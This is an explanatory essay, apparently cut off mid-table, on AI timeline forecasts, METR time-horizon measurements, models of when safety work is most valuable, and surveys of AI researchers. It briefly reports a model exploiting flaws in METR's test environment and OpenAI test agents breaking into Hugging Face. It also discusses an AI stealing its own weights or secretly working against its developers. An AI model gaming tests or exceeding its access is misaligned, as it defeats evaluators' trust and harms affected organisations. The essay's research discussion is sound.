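# Short AI timelines, public attention to AI risk, and the urgency of safety work

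## The question and the terms it needs

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers, professional forecasters and AI companies publish them, and people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI use them to decide what to work on and how fast. Some of these people argue that because very capable AI may arrive soon and few people are paying attention to what could go wrong, work done now to prevent the harm is worth much more than it would be in a crowded field or with decades to spare.

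The argument has three premises that evidence can support or undermine:

1. Very capable AI may come soon.
2. Attention to its risks is low.
3. Attention will not rise in time by itself.

The argument needs all of its premises. If capable AI is fifty years off, people who know far more about the systems can do most of the work later. If attention is already high, the marginal value of a newcomer's work (the good done by one more unit of it, given what others already do) falls. If attention is low today but will surge as the danger gets closer, the shortage will end without early work, which gives at most a head start. The premise about timing also determines what "in time" means, since a public that needs ten years to notice a problem would be quick enough if capable AI arrived in 2050 but much too slow if it arrived in 2029.

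People often reach the conclusion with a shorter argument. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues from an expected arrival in 2027 that pausing or slowing AI development is "incredibly urgent", because companies are not on track to make such a system safe. That reason concerns the state of the work and doesn't depend on how many people are watching. There is also some evidence that effort can rise in response to events. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented working weeks on safety and alignment grew 77% between January and September 2026, and that growth sped up after its response to a July security incident involving the firm Hugging Face. This is one company's count of its own effort, but it is relevant to the premise that attention rises by itself.

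Acting quickly also has risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### What counts as very capable AI, and as safety work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, which leaves room for disagreement about whether a given model qualifies. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about that moment, and perhaps to that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* contrasted his remark with the view of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs one of the tests on which Astra did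 best. Astra scored 99.9% on that test with specialised supporting software and 62.7% on the foundation's neutral setup, and the foundation said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on the institute's panel expects such a system around 2050. A claim that AGI is already here and a forecast that it is 25 years away may therefore refer to different things.

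High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a stricter standard, taken from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. It means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes plumbing and nursing, so a system could pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AGI and still fall well short of HLMI.

Safety work here means technical research, testing, policy and institution-building meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Usage of this term also varies. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of their report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI ability, dropping the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental questions that the 2025 edition covered. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a small circle of nonprofits, concerned mainly with existential risk,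 has nearly monopolised the term.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. In warnings that Mother Jones collected in November 2026, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, though such a disaster need not be existential. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research nonprofit, feared an existential outcome, in which AI systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

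### Concern, salience and attention

*Concern* about AI is how worried people say they are when someone asks. *Salience* is how they rank AI against other issues, or whether they name it unprompted. A voter in Ohio in the autumn of 2026 might tell a pollster that she is very worried about AI, then name prices as the country's most important problem and vote in November for the candidate who promises to bring them down. She has high concern about AI, but the issue has low salience for her.

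*Attention* is how much people read, search, report and talk about a subject in a given period. Suppose the same voter read three articles about AI agents breaking into company networks in the week the story ran, argued about them with her brother, and then read nothing more until Christmas. Her attention rose and fell, but her concern didn't change. Attention also depends on what else is happening. METR released a report on AI speeding up AI research on 5 November 2026, and Mother Jones noted that the midterm elections dominated the news that week.

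The distinction matters because the argument's premise is about attention, while most polls that make headlines measure concern. Polls from late 2026 find widespread worry about AI but also find that other issues rank higher, so people can cite surveys to argue either that the public cares or that it doesn't. Neither result settles how neglected the problem is, because that depends on how little effort it receives relative to its size. Effort can differ from public attention, since millions can read about a problem that hardly anyone is working on, or ignore one that a few hundred well-funded specialists are working hard on.

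### How to read a timeline

A useful AI timeline spreads probability over many years, though people quote timelines as single dates. Suppose a forecaster's median for AGI is 2036, meaning she thinks it is as likely to arrive by the end of that year as later or never. Many different near-term probabilities are compatible with that median. She might give AGI a 15% chance of arriving by 2029, while a colleague with the same median who is surer about the mid-2030s might give it only 2%. The difference matters to anyone deciding what has to be ready by 2029, because AGI by then is more than seven times as likely under the first forecast.

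Let F(t) be the probability that AGI arrives by year t. A safety project that will finish in year d comes too late with probability F(d). For a three-year project that starts now, that probability is F(2029), and the median arrival year gives only a rough idea of it. This is why someone can think AGI is probably more than a decade away and still consider the work urgent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides a real distribution to work through. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, AGI will exist by the institute's demanding definition and a majority of the panel will agree that it does. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecasts are a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 to include the one-in-five chance that it doesn't happen this century gives roughly 20% by 2039 (thirteen years from now), 40% by 2050 and 60% by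 2065. The overall median is therefore a little later than the well-known date of 2050, probably in the later 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

Forecasts can carry other conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so a successful campaign to slow development would delay arrival without proving them wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it depends on the crucial events coming after 2027, or if it fails when they come later.

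### Why people take short timelines seriously in late 2026

Much of the case rests on one measurement. METR (the name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) estimates how long a task an AI system can complete, where "long" refers to the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

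p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty. It does not mean that the AI works alone for that long, and agents usually finish several times faster than people when they finish at all.

The horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). By then the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure precisely. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and in May METR added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

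*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's next round of measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and that the exponential trend continued. The latest figures are second-hand. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a horizon of about a working week and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, down from about four months. If that rate held, a 40-hour horizon would grow about tenfold a year, reaching ten working weeks by late 2027 and about two working years by late 2028.

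People disagree about whether it will hold and what it would mean. Some of the objections are statistical. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. This actually makes recent progress look more impressive, since on Lee's figures the models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1 and have sped up since. Cheating is a messier problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment so often that the result depended heavily on how the testers scored those attempts.

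The more serious objection concerns the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them contrived and the human sample small and biased. METR grants that the tasks are much cleaner than real work because a computer can score them, they involve no colleagues, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Companies can train AI most easily on this sort of problem, where a machine can check the answer. The November results were poor on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

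OpenAI's records of its own research work offer a partial check. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Those rates are far below what a week-long horizon would suggest, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between such data and the forecasts is widening. He seems right that the benchmark overstates what AI can do in an office today. But the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, which is hardly reassuring about the next few years.

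The report METR released in election week moved forecasts more than any other event in the autumn. Its researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, extrapolating a steady trend may underestimate future progress. However, outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its assessors had found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

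Forecasts now range from 2027 to about 2050. Lifland and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Zvi puts the chance of that at somewhat under 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave the date of about 2050, but for a broader milestone, AI that beats strong professionals in every desk job. They answered in April and May, half a year before METR reported from inside Anthropic.

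## When short timelines make safety work more urgent

Forecasts for the arrival of very capable AI run from 2027 to 2050, but people don't need to wait for better forecasts to choose what to work on. They should consider how much their work would matter at each possible date, as well as how likely that date is. If very capable AI arrives early, people will have had less time to work on its dangers, so each person's contribution will count for more. Cotton-Barratt (2015) built a simple model of this effect in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied existential risk, and wanted to know whether AI safety researchers should prepare for an arrival within two decades or for a later one.

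### What one more person-year is worth

The model assumes that nobody knows whether making advanced AI safe will take 100 person-years of work or a million, and that the answer seems equally likely to fall in each tenfold step between those numbers. There are four steps, so every tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. An extra 10,000 person-years then adds about 7.5 points if 10,000 have already been done, but only about one point if 100,000 have. These returns are logarithmic, which means that equal percentage increases in effort bring equal gains.

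Let R be all the effort that a scenario will have received by the time AI arrives. The chance of success is

P = a + k ln R,

where a is a constant and k, the tractability, measures how strongly the chance of success responds to effort. The slope of that curve is k/R. If the scenario has probability p, one more unit of work aimed at it is therefore worth

V = p × k / R.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, after 10,000 person-years of safety work, and a 50% chance of arriving late, after 100,000 person-years. (In the other 30% of cases, it arrives in neither period.) If tractability is the same in both scenarios, an extra person-year is worth 0.2/10,000, or 20 per million, if aimed at the early scenario, and 0.5/100,000, or 5 per million, if aimed at the late one. Early-scenario work is therefore 4 times as valuable, even though the early scenario is less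 than half as likely.

Multiplying these scores by k turns them into probabilities. With the range of difficulty above, k is about 0.11, so one person-year has roughly a 1 in 460,000 chance of making the difference through the early scenario and 1 in 1.8 million through the late one. Because these chances are so small, the case for the work depends on the harm being very large.

Small changes to the assumptions move the comparison a long way:

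| Change to the example | Value of early-scenario work relative to late-scenario work |
|---|---|
| No change | 4 |
| Tractability halves in the early scenario | 2 |
| A surge of attention raises early effort to 40,000 person-years | 1 |
| Both of these changes | 0.5 |
| A surge comes only in the late scenario, raising its effort to 200,000 | 8 |

The bottom row bears on the premise that attention will not rise in time by itself. A surge of attention weakens the case for working on the early scenario only if it happens before an early arrival. If public concern takes fifteen years to produce laboratories and laws, all of that effort will go to the late scenario, and the early one will be even more neglected by comparison. Expecting people to take the risk seriously eventually is therefore a reason to work on early arrival, unless they will do so within two years, which would be a reason not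 to.

Logarithmic returns are an assumption, and Cotton-Barratt warned that the conclusion depends heavily on it. Suppose the value of one more person-year falls in proportion to 1/R^α instead of 1/R. In the example, early-scenario work is then worth 0.4 × 10^α times as much as late-scenario work. Logarithmic returns (α = 1) give a ratio of 4. If the chance of success grows with the square root of effort (α = 0.5), the ratio falls to about 1.3, and if every person-year helps equally (α = 0), early-scenario work is worth only 0.4 times as much. Some work may even have increasing returns at first. For example, half of the diplomacy that a treaty requires might achieve nothing, in which case adding one diplomat to an underfunded scenario would do little good. It is hard to see how anyone could measure α in advance for a problem that people may have only one chance to solve.

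### The estimates that researchers supplied

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at his institute for numbers. By "soon" he meant roughly human-level AI within 20 years, so by about 2035, and by "later" he meant 20 to 70 years off. In place of tractability he used a measure of relevance, meaning how useful work done now would be compared with work done just before AI arrives. His simple formula multiplies three ratios:

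- The probability of "soon" relative to "later". The median of eight estimates was 0.22, with a range from 0.17 to 1.7.
- The relevance of present work to "soon" relative to "later". The median of five estimates was 1.5, with a range from 0.5 to 3.
- The total effort that "later" will receive relative to "soon". The median of five estimates was 10, with a range from 1.4 to 30.

The medians multiply to 3.3, so extra work on an early arrival was estimated to be about three times as valuable. This result is fragile because the ranges are wide. Multiplying the lowest answers gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. No single colleague may have given all the lowest or all the highest answers, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

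That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. He also built a model on the opposite assumption, that research attracts more researchers and effort grows exponentially. A 1% boost to the work done so far then remains a 1% boost, and with logarithmic returns it is worth the same whenever AI arrives. The value of a person-year therefore depends on how much work already exists, not on the size of the field at the deadline, because one person-year is a larger percentage of a smaller total. His colleagues' median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much past work as the early one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models, and concluded only that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other.

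His probabilities look dated. For roughly similar periods, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies a ratio of about 0.5 (20% by 2039 against another 40% by 2065), more than double the one his colleagues gave in 2015. Keeping his other medians, the direct-work model would give 7.5 instead of 3.3. But the guess about effort dates from when the field was tiny, and recent growth may have raised or lowered the right figure.

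### How the deadline changes the best kind of work

So far the model treats all person-years of work as interchangeable. In practice people choose between writing a proof, founding an institute and training students, and the value of each depends on how long it has to take effect. The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project.

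Ord argued that the main reason to delay is nearsightedness, since people can understand a danger better and choose their work more wisely when the danger is close. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to making AI safe may discover that the approach was wrong, that another danger was greater, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

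If a field is heading the wrong way, correcting it sooner saves more wasted effort. Skills and well-run organisations are useful in all the years that follow, and building a movement can compound, because new members recruit others. Ord suggested that an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He was less sure about what he called serial depth, meaning that some research has to proceed in stages, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. This need for sequence also favours an early start, but he didn't know how many years of lead it requires.

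He therefore recommended a decade of mostly setting direction and building capacity, followed by more direct research. But he assumed, based on a survey of experts at the time, that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead. A shorter deadline changes the advice because compounding takes time. In a field that grows 20% a year, an early contribution multiplies about 240 times over thirty years, but only 1.7 times over three. Recruiting that would be the best use of a researcher's week with thirty years left is hardly better than doing the research herself with three. It also becomes easier to see which research will be useful as the systems get closer. Even on the essay's schedule, the decade of preparation ended in 2024.

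One reader of the essay suggested that people who work on safety sooner achieve more because they do a larger fraction of the total work. Another replied that they would simply be taking the easy problems and leaving harder ones for everybody else, so the two effects should cancel. The reply is correct on the logarithmic model, because R counts all the work done before AI arrives, and moving one person-year from 2028 to 2026 leaves it unchanged. The small number of safety researchers in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of neglectedness than it seems, because neglectedness depends on how many people will have worked on safety by the deadline. Starting early brings an extra benefit if the work attracts other people or if later research has to build on it, and both seem common. A third reader defended early research partly on the grounds that it gives a movement something to gather around.

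In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, considered what safety work would still be possible if very little time remained. His median forecast was that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company. He thought that even people with longer timelines should give this scenario more than a 10% chance, and that a danger this likely called for a detailed plan, but he couldn't find one. He imagined a company that had promised to carry out any plan he gave it, as long as its work was delayed by no more than three months.

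Hobbhahn proposed two minimum conditions. Nobody, including the AI itself, must be able to steal the company's model weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. And the first AI to speed up safety research greatly must not be secretly working against its developers, who will rely on it to help make its successors safe. His plan assumed that two or three years would bring no scientific breakthrough in controlling AI, no major treaty and no big change in how developers build the systems. That rules out most of what Ord had favoured in 2014, such as founding an academic discipline, which takes more than three years. A company could still hire a team within a month to monitor its own models.

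His forecast has been only partly right. He expected AI to do eight-hour machine-learning engineering tasks reliably by 2026. OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks of up to eight hours, though the comparison is a bit unfair to him because research is probably harder than engineering.

The three-month limit also shapes the plan more than the date does. A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* pointed out that the plan assumes governments stay out and relies entirely on technical tools, and asked for a version in which the US government curbs the race between companies. The AI Futures Project has since published a plan closer to that request. Its central part is a joint regime with China for regulating AI, according to *Introducing Plan A* by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan. Such an agreement would take a lot of diplomacy, so people who expect AI in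 2028 can disagree about whether it is worth attempting.

### Planning without a date

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), published by the research group Forethought twelve years after his first essay on the subject, Ord argues that disagreement among well-informed people is now so great that nobody should hold either short or long timelines. His own median for "transformative AI" is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defines the term as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In a later summary of his views, from an interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he can't rule out transformative AI arriving within nine months.

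A government facing uncertainty this wide can't simply choose the date it likes best. Ord compares a government that does so to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that it won't. He doesn't think governments can wait for the uncertainty to clear either, since it will probably last until the events themselves. He recommends hedging by putting more effort into early scenarios than their probability alone would justify, which is consistent with Cotton-Barratt's first model.

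Ord disagrees with many safety researchers about the rest of the portfolio. He thinks governments and universities hedge too little, but people who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early arrival rather than hedging. His example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A good author whose alternative is a mediocre policy memo should still write the book. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best option about half the time after accounting for timelines.

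The 80% is too generous by itself, as Ord acknowledges, because work on AI safety and governance is more neglected now than it will be later. Sometimes this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. In the worked example, a book that arrives after the early scenario keeps all of its value in the late one, but an extra person-year in the late scenario is worth only a quarter as much as in the early one. The book therefore has to be more than four times as productive as quick work aimed at the early scenario to be the better choice. Ord thinks compounding projects can be that productive, and cites Giving What We Can, the charity-pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009, which now has more than 10,000 members. But he picked a successful example, and most new organisations don't do as well.

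Long horizons also affect how to do the work. If AI arrives in 2035, a different US president will be in office, other companies may be leading, and China may have built its own strong chip industry. Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote. He concludes that people should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments, and less excited about plans that depend on present details.

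The sharpest disagreement with *Broad Timelines* came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter accepted most of the essay but thought most people should concentrate on short timelines, arguing that early scenarios are more dangerous and that measures are easier to design for a world that has barely changed. The commenter also argued that work aimed at an early arrival stays fairly useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

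The answer could depend on that last claim about transfer. In the worked example, suppose early-focused work keeps half its usefulness if AI comes late, and late-focused work keeps a quarter of its usefulness if AI comes early. The first then scores 20 + 2.5 = 22.5 per million and the second 5 + 5 = 10. The early-focused work's advantage falls from a factor of 4 to 2.25, because the choice matters less when both kinds of work help in either case. If the late-focused project also compounds, so that one person-year of it yields five by the time it is needed, it scores 25 + 5 = 30, more than the early-focused project. Ord and the commenter agree about most of the structure, but disagree about how often such projects exist and how soon AI is likely to arrive.

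### Too little time to matter

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that safety work is hopeless if AI arrives early. If AI that can replace its own developers comes next year, a new researcher will still be learning the field when it does. In the model, this objection only succeeds if tractability is much lower in the early scenario. In the example, early-scenario work keeps its lead unless its tractability falls to a quarter of the late-scenario value.

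Some safety work is too slow to help if advanced AI arrives soon. A five-year doctorate won't help with AI that arrives in 2029, except through whatever the student does along the way. Other work benefits from short timelines, since researchers can test a safeguard on the kind of system they are worried about. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought nearness was an advantage on balance, rating present work as 1.5 times more relevant to an early arrival. The objection that there is too little time is therefore mostly about who should do what. An experienced security engineer might do a great deal in eighteen months, while an undergraduate probably can't and may do better to prepare for 2035.

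Another response is to buy time. One reader of *Broad Timelines* complained that people put too much effort into technical safety work and not enough into delaying AI, since a short deadline makes the technical work less likely to succeed. With the earlier illustrative range of difficulty, the chance of success is 50% after 10,000 person-years and 75% after 100,000. Doubling effort in the early scenario, which has a 20% probability, raises the overall chance of success by 1.5 percentage points. Delaying AI from the early scenario to the late one raises it by 5 points. This comparison overstates the case for delay because it assumes that safety work continues at full strength in the extra years and doesn't account for the difficulty of arranging a pause. Still, it shows why people who believe in short timelines so often campaign to delay AI.

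### Long timelines can be urgent too

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued for years that a distant danger can require immediate work. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, according to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, an alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. In an earlier article prompted by the film *Transcendence*, Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, urged everyone to ask what they could do now to improve the odds.

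In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell answered Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who had compared worrying about such AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin working on a solution. Work has to start by the arrival date minus the preparation time. If preparation takes twenty years, work has to start by 2030 for a 2050 arrival and should have started by 2015 for a 2035 arrival.

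According to this argument, safety work can be urgent even if timelines are long, and the dispute is then over how long preparation will take, which forecasters rarely estimate.

The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing Russell's *Human Compatible*, objected that the book hadn't come close to justifying so large a request. He wrote that people are very far from knowing even the rough outlines of such distant AI. By contrast, an asteroid has a known orbit, and engineers know what pushing a rock involves. This is the problem Ord calls nearsightedness, and it was a fair criticism in 2019. It has less force if AI of this kind arrives in the next few years, because it would probably resemble the agents that companies already run. If it arrives in 2050, Hanson may still be right, because large language models went from not existing to dominating the field in under a decade, and another change of that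 size could make much of today's research irrelevant.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that the old distinction between short and long timelines has mostly disappeared. Before ChatGPT, she wrote, people with short timelines thought very advanced AI might come in 10 or 20 years, and they wanted to start preparing at once because preparation could take that long. Sceptics saw no evidence that it would come within about 30 years and thought the effort a waste. The disagreement was sensible then, but by 2025 many of the sceptics were themselves forecasting 10 or 20 years. In her subtitle, Toner calls the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "jarring".

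Anyone who found the argument for preparation convincing when advanced AI seemed 20 years away should still find it convincing now, whichever side of the current debate they take. But not all sceptics have shortened their timelines as much as she suggests. A year after her essay, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute still gave a median date of about 2050.

### The price of a wrong date

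Preparing for an early arrival that doesn't happen uses up money, careers and trust, which worried Cotton-Barratt in 2015. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, it almost certainly won't, and in hindsight the chance will seem to have been close to zero. It is hard to ask people to spend twenty years on work that will probably look wasted. He thought the prospect of this embarrassment would, if anything, lead people to do too little work on early scenarios.

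Short timelines don't clearly mean that donors should spend sooner, because a donor who waits can invest. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* tried to calculate the best schedule and concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that donors "should probably be spending more now". It estimates that funding connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, grew 37% a year between 2015 and 2021, a rate that doubles the total every 2.2 years. An individual donor's savings don't grow that fast when most of the increase comes from new donors, so this growth is a weak reason to wait. Saved money can also be lost. The FTX Foundation, which the paper names as an important funder, ended when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. A schedule for a whole movement's budget is also not much help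 to one donor, whose best choice depends on how the others respond.

Credibility may be the hardest thing to replace. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI overtakes its makers in 2027. Many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction, and Ord expects some people to treat the whole subject as discredited when 2027 passes without the events in the story. Commenting under the forum copy of *Broad Timelines*, an *AI 2027* co-author explained that the lead author's median was 2027 when the writing began. It moved to 2028 when the draft was nearly finished, and changing the text would have taken a lot of work. Another commenter thought the story should have used 2029 or 2030, because the public would remember only that the "tech-bro idiots" had been wrong again.

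A loud warning about short timelines can reduce later safety work if it proves wrong. In the illustrative model, a warning about 2027 that doubles safety work in the early scenario raises the overall chance of success by 1.5 percentage points. If the embarrassment of a false alarm would drive away a fifth of the effort in the late scenario, that lowers the overall chance by 1.2 points, and the warning is just about worth giving. If it would drive away a quarter, the loss is 1.6 points and the warning does more harm than good. Nobody knows the real percentages, but credibility clearly belongs in the calculation, and people who see an early arrival as the only case that matters tend to leave it out.

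Giving a range instead of a year should reduce the damage. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out an arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. One reader doubted this would work on his friends because he thought they would find even a simple range confusing.

Forecasts can also underestimate the pace of AI progress. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page in the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. One miss doesn't prove that forecasters are always too slow, and the people who chose this example already believed that they were. The page argues for acting soon without claiming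 to know when worrisome AI will be developed.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and bases its case on at least a 1% chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within five years. That may well be enough to justify some work, but not to prioritize early scenarios over late ones. If the chance of an early arrival is 1% and the other numbers in the example stay the same, work on early scenarios is worth a fifth as much as work on late ones. Prioritizing early scenarios requires a probability closer to the 20% that Ord gives for the next five years.

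### If AI spreads slowly

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a deadline. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly even after the tools work. A hospital, for example, doesn't hand diagnosis over to an AI as soon as the AI passes a medical exam. They think it is better to build resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, than to race to prevent a sudden catastrophe.

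Slow adoption is plausible even to people who take superintelligence seriously. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compares a brilliant new AI to an exceptionally bright graduate, who still has a lot to learn about any job. Depending on the work, a superintelligence could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to become as competent as a senior employee. If most of the danger comes with wide use, that delay adds years to the deadline and allows far more effort before it, which makes the early scenario less likely and less neglected.

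However, some dangers can arise before an AI system has any customers. An AI company can use a system to speed up its own research long before any hospital buys it, and an attacker needs only one copy. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face. Slow adoption across the economy protects much better against mass unemployment than against incidents like that.

Resilience also takes time to build, so those who choose it still have reason to start now. Four days after her essay on timelines, Toner published another arguing that the way to handle misuse is to make good use of "adaptation buffers", not to try to stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading. An adaptation buffer is the period between a leading company first achieving a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. Toner expects advanced AI much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor do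 but recommends a similar policy, because defences such as patched software and better disease surveillance are useful whether it arrives in 2029 or 2050. In the worked example, work that is equally useful in both scenarios scores 25 per million, more than work that helps only in the early one.

The main disagreement is about harms that allow no recovery. A city can restore its power after a cyberattack and learn from the experience. If humanity permanently lost control of its future to AI systems, nobody would be able to restore it. Resilience could help only beforehand, by preventing the smaller failures that lead to that loss. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this outcome too speculative to drive policy. Someone who thinks it has even a few percent chance of happening in the next decade will want to put part of the effort into prevention soon.

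## What researchers and forecasters expect

Many AI researchers put the chance of such a loss at well above a few percent. The longest record of their views is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016. The project asks researchers when machines will match people and how badly that could go. It has kept most of the wording the same, so the answers also show how opinion has changed.

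### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts sends its surveys to people who have recently published at leading research venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences. The team added four more venues for the 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), and found that researchers who published there held similar opinions.

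AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of an outcome like extinction | Want safety research prioritised more |
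|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% | 47% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% | 72% |

(The 2059 comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, its first report on that round. Grace and colleagues later gave 2060.)

The dates in the table don't describe a typical researcher. In 2023, each participant gave three points on a curve, for example the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve F_i(t) to each person's answers and averaged the curves:

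F(t) = (1/n) × Σ F_i(t).

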